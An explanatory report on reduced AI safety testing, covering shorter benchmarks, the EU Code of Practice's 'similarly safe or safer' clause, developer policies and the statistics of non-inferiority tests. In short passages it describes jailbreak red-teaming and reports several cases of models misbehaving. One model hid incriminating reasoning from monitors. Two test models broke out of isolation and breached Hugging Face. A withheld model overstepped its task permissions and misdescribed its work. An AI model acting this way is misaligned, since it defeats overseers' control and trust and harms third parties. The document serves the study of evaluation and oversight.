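# Reduced safety testing of AI systems and the statistical standard for calling it equivalent to full testing

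## Three ways to test less, and what it means to call a shorter test equivalent

Reduced safety testing means evaluating an AI model with less effort than a full test, which includes all the questions, expert work and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To save money and time, a developer may use fewer questions, examine fewer versions of the model, or test less often. People judge the reduced test against the full one. Whether developers can test less without giving up safety is largely a statistical problem, similar to the problem in medicine of how much evidence it takes to show that a cheaper treatment works as well as the established one.

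### What a safety test consists of, and why it costs so much

Researchers usually evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some evaluations measure what the model can do, for example in hacking or biology. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can give many models the same test.

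Red-teaming is less orderly. People or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses. They often use a jailbreak, which is a harmful request reworked so that the model answers it instead of refusing, for example by adding a phrase or using an unusual encoding. A judge, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another language model, then decides whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attacks the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give these definitions in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and warn that the judge is often a very imperfect substitute for the standard of harm the evaluator has in mind.

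Every part of this costs money, and the costs multiply. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compiles the costs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with one attempt at each task. But models behave somewhat randomly, so a single attempt can overstate how well they perform. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the evaluators required consistency over eight runs. Attempting every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to roughly $320,000.

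Safety evaluators face the same multiplication. A common protocol gives the model each harmful prompt once or three times, with the randomness turned off. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), this takes few resources and covers many kinds of risk, but evaluators cannot work out from so few samples how often the same prompt would produce a harmful answer in repeated use.

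Human work can also make testing expensive. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a benchmark on mental-health conversations that required about 125,000 calls to models, but its largest cost was 218 hours of human work, including training reviewers and checking whether they agreed with one another. Those results cover only one version of a model, and developers save many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, during training. The Pythia project, for example, published 2,464 checkpoints for research. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions each year.

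Time often limits testing more than money does. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to a voluntary standard among evaluators. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

### Fewer questions, fewer versions, fewer dates

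The most studied way to test less is to ask fewer questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers and reports that on several popular benchmarks, less than 20% of the questions can give results close to those of the whole set. According to Hugging Face, one research group cut a general-knowledge benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because many questions measure the same ability, and only a small share of them reveal differences between models. For agents, researchers have managed a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times, because each task is long and its outcome noisy.

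A developer can also test one version and apply the result to others. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions among the grounds for lighter duties. Another FAR.AI talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (the large, middle and small models of Anthropic's Claude family) and wants to release all three. If it demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, it has little more to do for those. Results from a less capable model can also be applied to a more capable one. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025), relying on the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had done certain costly misuse tests only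 on older, less capable models. This saves the same effort but is much harder to defend, because the older model may lack the ability that makes the newer one dangerous.

Finally, a developer can test only on certain dates. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model just once, in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. It also warns that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) instead proposes a testing period before internal use, with no checkpoint allowed to do internal work until a fixed number of days after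 the developer has registered it with an auditor.

The statistical remedy depends on how the developer reduced testing. If it asked fewer questions, the main danger is an unlucky or lopsided sample, and asking more makes an unlucky one less likely. More questions don't help in the other two cases, because asking Opus another ten thousand in June provides no direct observation of Haiku, or of Opus in September.

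### Comparing two tests, and comparing two models

"Equivalent" can refer to two quite different comparisons, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One kind of equivalence claim compares protocols. The model stays the same, and the evaluator wants to know whether the short test leads to the same verdict as the full one. Ling and colleagues define their whole field this way, requiring the result of the partial evaluation to lie within a stated tolerance of the full result, at a lower cost. An evaluator can check such a claim directly by running both tests on several models, or by discarding most of the stored answers from a full test, and seeing how far the result moves.

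The other is a comparison of models. The developer has already assessed a reference model thoroughly and wants to skip the full test for a new model by showing that it is no more dangerous. OpenAI's launch documents contain many such comparisons, though OpenAI did not use them to skip testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated jailbreaks known from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated red-teaming. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, which makes it harder to monitor. A new model can therefore meet the standard of "no more dangerous than the reference"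 in one respect and fail it in another.

Whether a short test matches the full test and whether a new model is as safe as the reference model are separate questions. A short test may reproduce the full test's result almost perfectly and show that the new model is worse, while a badly chosen one may misjudge two models that are equally safe. Error in the short test can also hide a real difference between the models. Suppose the reference model gave harmful answers to 3% of the prompts in a full test, and the new model gives harmful answers to 3% of the prompts in a short one. If the short test leaves out prompts that the new model handles badly, the new model's rate on the full test might be 5%, and the two models appear equal only because of which prompts were left out. Giving both models the same short test helps only to the extent that its error is the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues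 give a medical example of the general problem. Nobody would compare survival after three years under the old treatment with survival after two years under the new one, however many patients took part. They show that such mismatches are common in red-teaming.

### Score, decision and assurance

Evaluators also have to say what the reduced test is supposed to preserve. This may be the score the full test would have produced, the release decision, or the assurance people have about harm once the model is in use.

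A short test can come close to the full test's score and still lead to a different decision. Suppose a developer releases a model only if it gives harmful answers to at most 5% of the test prompts. If the full test would find 4.8% and the short test finds 5.3%, the scores differ by only half a point, but the short test blocks a release that the full test would allow. If the scores are 1% and 3%, they differ by two points, but the model is released either way. A developer who only needs the decision can therefore stop early when the result is far from the limit, but has to keep testing when it is near. Company safety frameworks largely tie decisions to test results in this way. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them, if a developer finds that a model has some dangerous ability, stronger safeguards follow.

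Assurance is the hardest to preserve, partly because the full test may not provide much of it. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ meaningfully, and evaluators have to calculate their uncertainty differently. A difference between two models may be clear on the benchmark's questions but not across the wider universe. A short test that reproduces the benchmark score preserves only the measure of performance on the benchmark's own questions. Actual use also involves users and attackers whom no benchmark author foresaw, and a short test that faithfully copies the full test will have the same blind spots. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure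 that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model.

Small errors in a safety score matter more near the top of the scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of two models that look similarly safe, with scores of 0.957 and 0.999, though their estimated underlying safety can differ by nearly five standard units. If the scores are shares of safe answers, the first model gives 43 harmful answers per thousand and the second gives one, so an error of about four percentage points can correspond to a 43-fold difference in harmful answers.

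### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

It is a mistake, though a natural one, to defend a reduced test or a new model by reporting that a standard significance test found no significant difference between two results. A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are strong evidence against it. A small amount of data cannot provide strong evidence, so the test does not reject the assumption even if it is false.

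Suppose a reference model gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 attack prompts and a new model to 5 of them. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with the new model being anywhere from about 2 percentage points better to about 8 points worse. If the true rates were 2% and 5%, the new model would give harmful answers two and a half times as often, yet a comparison of this size would miss the difference more than four times out of five.

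Worse, the mistake gives a developer who wants to pass a reason to collect as little data as possible. With ten prompts instead of 100, a model that gave four harmful answers when the reference model gave none would still show "no significant difference" by the usual exact test.

The remedy is to assume that the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing any data, the evaluator sets a margin, which is the largest difference that still counts as close enough, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the simplest procedure, which is to compute the range of differences that the data support and check whether the whole range lies on the acceptable side of the margin. An equivalence test concludes that the difference lies within the margin in both directions, while a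 non-inferiority test concludes only that any worsening is within the margin. In the example with 100 prompts and a margin of 2 points, the range reaches 8 points on the bad side, so there are too few data to accept the new model or to show that it is worse.

A statistically significant difference can also be trivial. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it act in several steps. For one type of scaffold, the overall change was statistically significant but within the paper's margin of ±2 points. This can happen because significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, which is also why a test with too little data can miss a serious difference.

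People often claim equivalence without testing for it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model (one stored in a smaller, less precise form) performs as well as its original. None came with a numerical margin declared in advance. Singh objects that readers cannot check the claims, but does not call any of them false. In Singh's own experiment, two compressed forms of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, which many would report as a tie. Even if the two were truly equal on average, Singh would have needed 2,730 problems to have a good chance of proving them equivalent within 2 points.

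Two kinds of error remain possible once the margin is set. The first, false acceptance, is concluding that the result is close enough when the true difference exceeds the margin. The evaluator fixes the permitted risk of this beforehand, conventionally at 5%. The second is failing to accept a new model or a shorter test that really is close enough. This happens more often when the test has low power, meaning a low probability of reaching the conclusion it was designed to establish when that conclusion is true. The developer then has to pay for more data or for the full test. In an ordinary significance test, which is designed to detect a difference, low power means that dangerous differences go unnoticed.

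For most safety purposes non-inferiority is the right claim, because differences in the two directions do not matter equally. Giving fewer harmful answers than the reference model is no reason to send a new model back for full testing. Similarly, when a short test informs a release decision, overstating the harm wastes some of the developer's effort, but understating it may lead to the release of a dangerous model. Equivalence in both directions matters when the measured level of harm has a further use, such as when a regulator tracks it from one version to the next. An overstated figure this year would then make next year's model look like an improvement.

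## What regulators and developers already accept in place of full testing

European regulators and the largest AI developers already accept reduced tests in some circumstances, which they have set out in writing. Their rules often amount to a non-inferiority claim without a numerical margin. Rulebooks and company reports are good evidence of what regulators and developers accept, but only a comparison with full tests could show whether they are right to accept it.

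### Full and lighter tests under the European Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has the official text and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026 the page still had the July 2025 text and mentioned no revision. The signatories have set up a taskforce to apply the Code consistently.

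A signatory must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the European market. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each of them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The tests require skilled teams, serious attempts to bring out everything the model can do, and independent outside evaluators. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length for most of these evaluations, but do not set it as a minimum. The signatory must repeat the assessment if something, such as further training, access to new tools or more computing power for each answer, materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. It may keep any parts of the earlier assessment that still hold.

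Measure 1.2 of the Code provides for "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, between full assessments. The company runs them at trigger points it chooses, which may depend on elapsed time, the amount of training computation, the stage of development or how many people have access. It must describe and justify these points in the safety framework it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for such models. The lighter tests are meant to show when the company should investigate further, and they do not replace the full assessment before release.

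Light tests are also exempt from the quality standard for full tests, which includes internal validity. Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and measurements of statistical power among the ways to demonstrate internal validity. The exemption is a large concession because, if a light test finds nothing, the earlier full assessment stays in force, however few observations the signatory made. A signatory can therefore comply without working out how large a change its light tests would detect.

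Two passages in the Code's preamble leave room for further reductions. Under the first, signatories will often have to use the most advanced methods available, unless they can "conclusively" rule out the risk with less advanced ones. Under the second, if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, other companies should consider adopting those means. Both passages put the burden of proof on whoever wants to test less, as a non-inferiority test does, but neither defines what would count as proof.

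### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code's main concession to companies with several models depends on comparing a model with a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions in Appendix 2.1. First, either the company has completed the full assessment of the reference model, judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, or the reference model was on the market before the Code's publication. Second, the company has enough insight into the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code presumes if the company developed the model itself. Third, there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

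The alternative for older models admits some that never went through the Code's assessment. The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as examples of the most advanced models on the European market at the time. All three meet the date condition, including o3, which testers reportedly had only days to examine. This matters less each year, because a new model must score no higher than its reference, and few models that a leading company would release at the end of 2026 are as weak as o3.

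Under Appendix 2.2, a new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could bring about the harm in question.
2. On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, all the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
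3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

A company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for reduced testing on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. Each comparison is also between two specific versions. If the company later gives the model new tools, it counts as a different version, and the old comparison does not cover it.

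The second condition is a non-inferiority claim without a numerical margin. Low scores count in a model's favour because a model that knows less biology can give less help with a biological weapon. The benchmarks may be light-weight, but the company has to run them as rigorously as its full tests. It may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk. The company has to set both the "negligible margin of error", which makes it easier for a model to qualify, and the "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which makes it harder.

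The third condition is the weakest. The benchmarks measure only a model's capabilities, but a model can become more dangerous without becoming more capable, for example by deceiving its users more often or ignoring limits on its task. Such a change disqualifies the new model only if the company knows of it or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. The less a company tests the new model's behaviour, the fewer such changes it will know of and the easier the condition will be to meet.

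The two appendices also do not expressly prevent a chain of comparisons. A company could put a similarly safe model through the assessment, with its permitted exemptions, and then propose it as the reference for the next model. Each model might be only slightly more capable than the one before, but the last could be far more capable than the first.

### What such a model is excused from

The table sets out the duties that change when a model qualifies, and the main one that does not.

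| Duty | Ordinary model with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by independent outside evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) | Required, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required |
| New full assessment and updated report at least every six months, for a company's most capable models | Required, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month | Not required, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified |
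| Published summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| The company's own assessment and report to the AI Office before release | Required | Required, with reasons why both models meet the conditions |

Under the clause, a company still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks, decide whether the risks are acceptable and monitor the model after release. The work it can leave out is mostly that done by outsiders, along with the six-monthly repetition. This is narrower than the talk *The EU Code of Practice* implies. A speaker there called the clause "pretty broad ranging", and the talk's example of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku suggests that a company has little left to do for its smaller models.

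Outside evaluation is an odd step to drop here, because the company itself decides that its new model resembles the old one, and outside evaluators might have discovered that it does not. Only the AI Office receives the full justification, and it has to judge the comparison largely from the company's own measurements. Other researchers may not even see a summary. There is a reasonable case for dropping the step, since qualified evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on a new and more capable model than on a smaller version of it, but that case depends on the comparison being right.

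A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are not acceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model that the dependent model can match, or to complete everything it had skipped. Appendix 2.2 does not require it to withdraw the dependent model in the meantime. Another rule partly makes up for this by giving a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a model's report. The term covers reference models and those compared with them, so an accident with a reference model can force a new assessment of every model that relied on it well before the six months are over.

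### When developers require a new assessment

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 publicly summarises the framework that the company maintains to comply with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. Before deployment, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations" on each model the framework covers. These are proxies, meaning tests of something easier to measure than the danger itself, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores suggest that the model may have reached a higher tier of risk. When OpenAI then analyses whether the model has reached a threshold, it considers more resource-intensive evidence, such as red-teaming by human experts and tests by third parties.

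The proxy tests work somewhat like medical screening tests. According to OpenAI, some of them can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Screening models this way is a sensible use of limited expert time if the tests are good enough proxies that they rarely miss a dangerous model. OpenAI partly guards against such misses by treating the abilities it brings out in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

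OpenAI may run lighter tests "from time to time" after a model's release. It mentions two triggers, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, but gives no amount of computation or fixed interval for these tests. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether to update the report, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption is stricter, applying only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, its tools and access) have not changed at all. If a model became more deceptive but no more capable, the Code's six-month rule would require a reassessment, while OpenAI's exemption could cover it. OpenAI does promise an update whenever the basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined, but this depends on someone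 noticing the change.

Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment of a model if the model's effective compute had risen fourfold since the last assessment, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025). Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

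Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed at most three months between evaluations. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and that the delay had let its teams bring out the model's abilities more fully. It therefore extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. Testing at intervals is safe only if a model cannot become dangerous between tests, and an earlier version of the policy had called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal because abilities were then improving smoothly with scale.

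In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this scheme with Risk Reports, which cover all its deployed models together. They appear every three to six months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic can also update its account of a single model's risks between reports, and it refined the rules for doing so in May 2026. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. One of its recommendations for the whole industry is that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of one for each release.

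Anthropic has largely replaced the fourfold rule with scheduled reports and its own judgement. An advantage of the new scheme is that a report must cover the overall danger from Anthropic's models, taking its safeguards into account, whereas the old trigger depended on how much one model had changed since its last test. But an auditor could check a fourfold increase much more easily than whether the company has judged correctly that a model needs no separate analysis. Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the new policy and argues that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

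Outside review could compensate for some of this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the policy at first guaranteed such a review only if the model was "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic considered the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, has also been able to request a review.

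Google, the parent company of Google DeepMind, has signed the whole Code. The Code therefore requires Google to fully assess its Gemini models with systemic risk before release, and sets the conditions under which Google may treat one of them as similarly safe.

### Evidence borrowed from earlier models

Developers rely on earlier models in their safety reports as well as in their rules. In its safety report for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI wrote that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning. It gave no such result for the newer models, The Decoder reported. Evaluators fine-tune a model to find out what a determined person could get it to do with some extra training. OpenAI said that no standard required such tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

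Anthropic has used an earlier model to decide which new models need an additional risk report. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's abilities. Weaker models don't need one under this commitment. Anthropic made the promise because it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and because the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

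The later Risk Reports combine both uses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates its analysis of misaligned behaviour on Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", and covers the other models in about a page. Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make that experience a poor guide when it mattered most. Anthropic therefore also relies on its training methods and on a direct assessment of the models.

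Anthropic has also compared automated testing with human testing. It runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed in October, after the company compared an automated red-teaming system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. This comparison is closer to a real test of equivalence than anything in the policies, because both methods faced the same kind of safeguard. However, the criterion was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which is a matter of judgement. An automated system could meet it and still miss an unusual attack that a human participant would have found.

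### OpenAI's testing time in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. By April 2025 they had days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and one current tester called this reckless. The people who complained also said the tests were less thorough.

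OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is plausible for part of the work, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so fewer days need not mean fewer observations. But the tests for biological misuse that OpenAI had promised needed specially made data, fine-tuning and outside experts, and automation speeds up that work much less. Neither side's account is enough to tell whether the shorter tests missed anything, because the sources were anonymous, OpenAI was defending itself, and a test's duration is a poor measure of its statistical power.

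A second dispute concerned which version OpenAI had tested. Evaluators had sometimes tested a checkpoint while the company kept developing the model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, but The Decoder's account of this equivalence claim gives no figure for how large a difference would still have counted as "nearly identical". The claim may well have been true, but these tests did not cover whatever had changed since the checkpoint, and a short period of further training can alter a model's behaviour far more than its general ability. The Code, which appeared three months later, includes further training after the main run among its examples of changes that can call for a new assessment if they materially affect the model.

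In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model had revealed unwanted behaviour that its usual pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

The same month, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather more evidence of alignment (the model behaving as intended). Even this more cautious approach uses results from a smaller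 run to decide about a larger one.

In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its task and permissions, or for how it described its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and the qualities on which it fell short. Comparing ability scores, as in the Code's second condition, could easily have failed to detect the problem, which was in how the model used its abilities.

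According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI writes that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but give it greater confidence. This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can observe a delayed release more easily than they can judge the evidence the delay produced. A model must also now pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees use it for practical work and another before the public can use it, so some of the evidence must exist well before launch.

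## The mathematics of showing that two results are close enough

The rules and policies now in force mostly don't specify a number for the margin. Once someone has chosen one, the rest is standard statistics, much of it from drug trials. An evaluator can use the same formulas to judge whether a result is good enough and to calculate, before testing starts, how many questions the test needs.

### Hypotheses, test statistics and confidence intervals

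Let Δ be the new model's true harm rate minus the reference model's, so a positive Δ means the new model is worse. D is the difference the evaluator observes on n questions, and its standard error, SE, measures how much D typically differs from Δ by chance. The margin is m.

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model is unacceptably worse:

H₀: Δ ≥ m, against H₁: Δ < m

The evaluator computes Z = (D − m) / SE and accepts the new model if Z is −1.645 or lower. If the true difference is exactly at the margin, chance produces a value that low only 5% of the time, and if the difference is larger, less often still. False acceptance therefore stays at or below 5%. Rearranging the rule gives

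D + 1.645 × SE ≤ m

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest worsening consistent with the data. This value must be within the margin.

For equivalence in both directions, the standard procedure is TOST, short for two one-sided tests:

H₀: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m, against H₁: −m < Δ < m

Here the evaluator needs (D + m) / SE to be at least 1.645, which rules out a large improvement, and (D − m) / SE to be at most −1.645, which rules out a large worsening. This is the same as checking that the whole interval from D − 1.645 × SE to D + 1.645 × SE lies between −m and m. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* gives the general rule that a test with error rate α uses a 100(1 − 2α)% interval, so a 5% test uses a 90% interval. The narrower interval is enough because the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the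 margin at once, so only one of the two tests can be wrong.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, shows how much a finding of equivalence depends on the margin. In one comparison, the success rates differed by 2.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2, so the two conditions are equivalent at a margin of 10 points but not at 5. Of all 15 comparisons, three passed at 5 points and all 15 passed at 10. An evaluator who picked the margin after seeing these data could have decided whether the other 12 counted as equivalent.

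### Why both models should answer the same questions

SE determines the cost of the test. An evaluator can make it much smaller by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one question at a time.

Let b be the number of questions on which only the new model gives a harmful answer, and c the number on which only the reference model does. The observed difference is then D = (b − c) / n. Questions on which both models behave well, or both behave badly, cancel out. Only the discordant questions contribute chance variation, and if p is the share of questions that are discordant,

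SE = √((p − Δ²) / n) ≈ √(p / n)

because Δ² is tiny for the small differences at issue. Had the two models answered separate sets of questions, with a harm rate of h each, the standard error would have been √(2h(1 − h) / n).

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, report that a compressed model and its original typically each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on about 10%. An evaluator who ignored the fact that both models answered the same questions would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, and would need five times as many questions for the same precision.

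Pairing often helps less on safety tests. Discordance cannot exceed the sum of the two harm rates, so two models that each give harmful answers to 3% of prompts can disagree on at most 6%. If they never fail on the same prompt, discordance reaches 6% and pairing gains nothing. If they share half of their failures, discordance falls to 3% and pairing halves the number of questions needed. Pairing therefore helps most when the new model fails on the same prompts as the old one.

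Some discordance comes from how the models are run rather than from the models themselves. Kübler and colleagues point out that even with the randomness turned off, one model can answer the same question differently depending on the hardware, the software or the batch of requests being processed. They cite work in which such effects changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. An evaluator can measure this noise by running the reference model twice and counting the questions on which its answers differ.

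Their own procedure is a version of McNemar's 1947 test. It uses only the discordant questions, which exactly one of the two models answered correctly, and tests whether the new model got significantly more than half of them wrong. It can detect small changes; in one case it attributed a 0.79-point drop in accuracy to real degradation, with about a 2 in 100,000 probability of seeing such a result by chance. But it is a significance test, so the evaluator also needs a margin before accepting a model.

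Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree, since these add work but no information about the difference. They cut one benchmark by almost half this way. This is riskier in a safety test, because the evaluator has to guess from earlier models which questions will be discordant, and a new model may fail on a prompt that every earlier model handled well. The margin also has to change with the question set. A net worsening on 43 questions is 2 percentage points if the test has 2,164 questions, but 14 points if only the 303 discordant questions are kept.

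### How many questions a comparison needs

The sample size follows from the decision rule. Suppose the two models are in truth equally safe. D then varies around zero, and with 80% probability it stays below 0.842 × SE. The new model passes if D is at most m − 1.645 × SE. For a power of 80%, the margin must therefore cover both quantities:

m = (1.645 + 0.842) × SE

Putting in √(p / n) for SE and solving for n gives

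n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × p / m² ≈ 6.18 × p / m²

With 14% discordance and a margin of 2 percentage points, this comes to 2,164 questions. The models would disagree on about 303 of them, and the new model would pass if the questions where only it gave a harmful answer outnumbered those where only the other model did by no more than 14.

If a developer can run only 520 questions, the standard error is 1.64 points. Even if the two models tie exactly, the data are still consistent with a worsening of about 2.7 points, so the new model cannot pass. With about 950 questions, a tie is enough to pass, but an equally safe model would pass only about half the time.

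The margin affects the required number of questions, n, much more than discordance does, because n grows with 1/m². Halving the margin to 1 point raises the requirement to 8,656 questions. The example also assumes high harm rates for a safety test, since 14% discordance is possible only if the two models' harm rates add up to at least 14%. For two models with harm rates of 2%, an evaluator might expect 3% discordance but would be unlikely to accept a 2-point margin, which would allow the rate to double. With a half-point margin, the test would need about 7,400 questions.

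The number of questions needed also depends on the assumption that the models are equally safe. If the new model is really 1 point worse, only 1 point of a 2-point margin is left to allow for chance, and the test again needs 8,656 questions. If it is 1 point safer, 962 are enough. A developer can therefore prove non-inferiority with far less testing when its model has clearly improved than when it has become slightly, but still acceptably, less safe.

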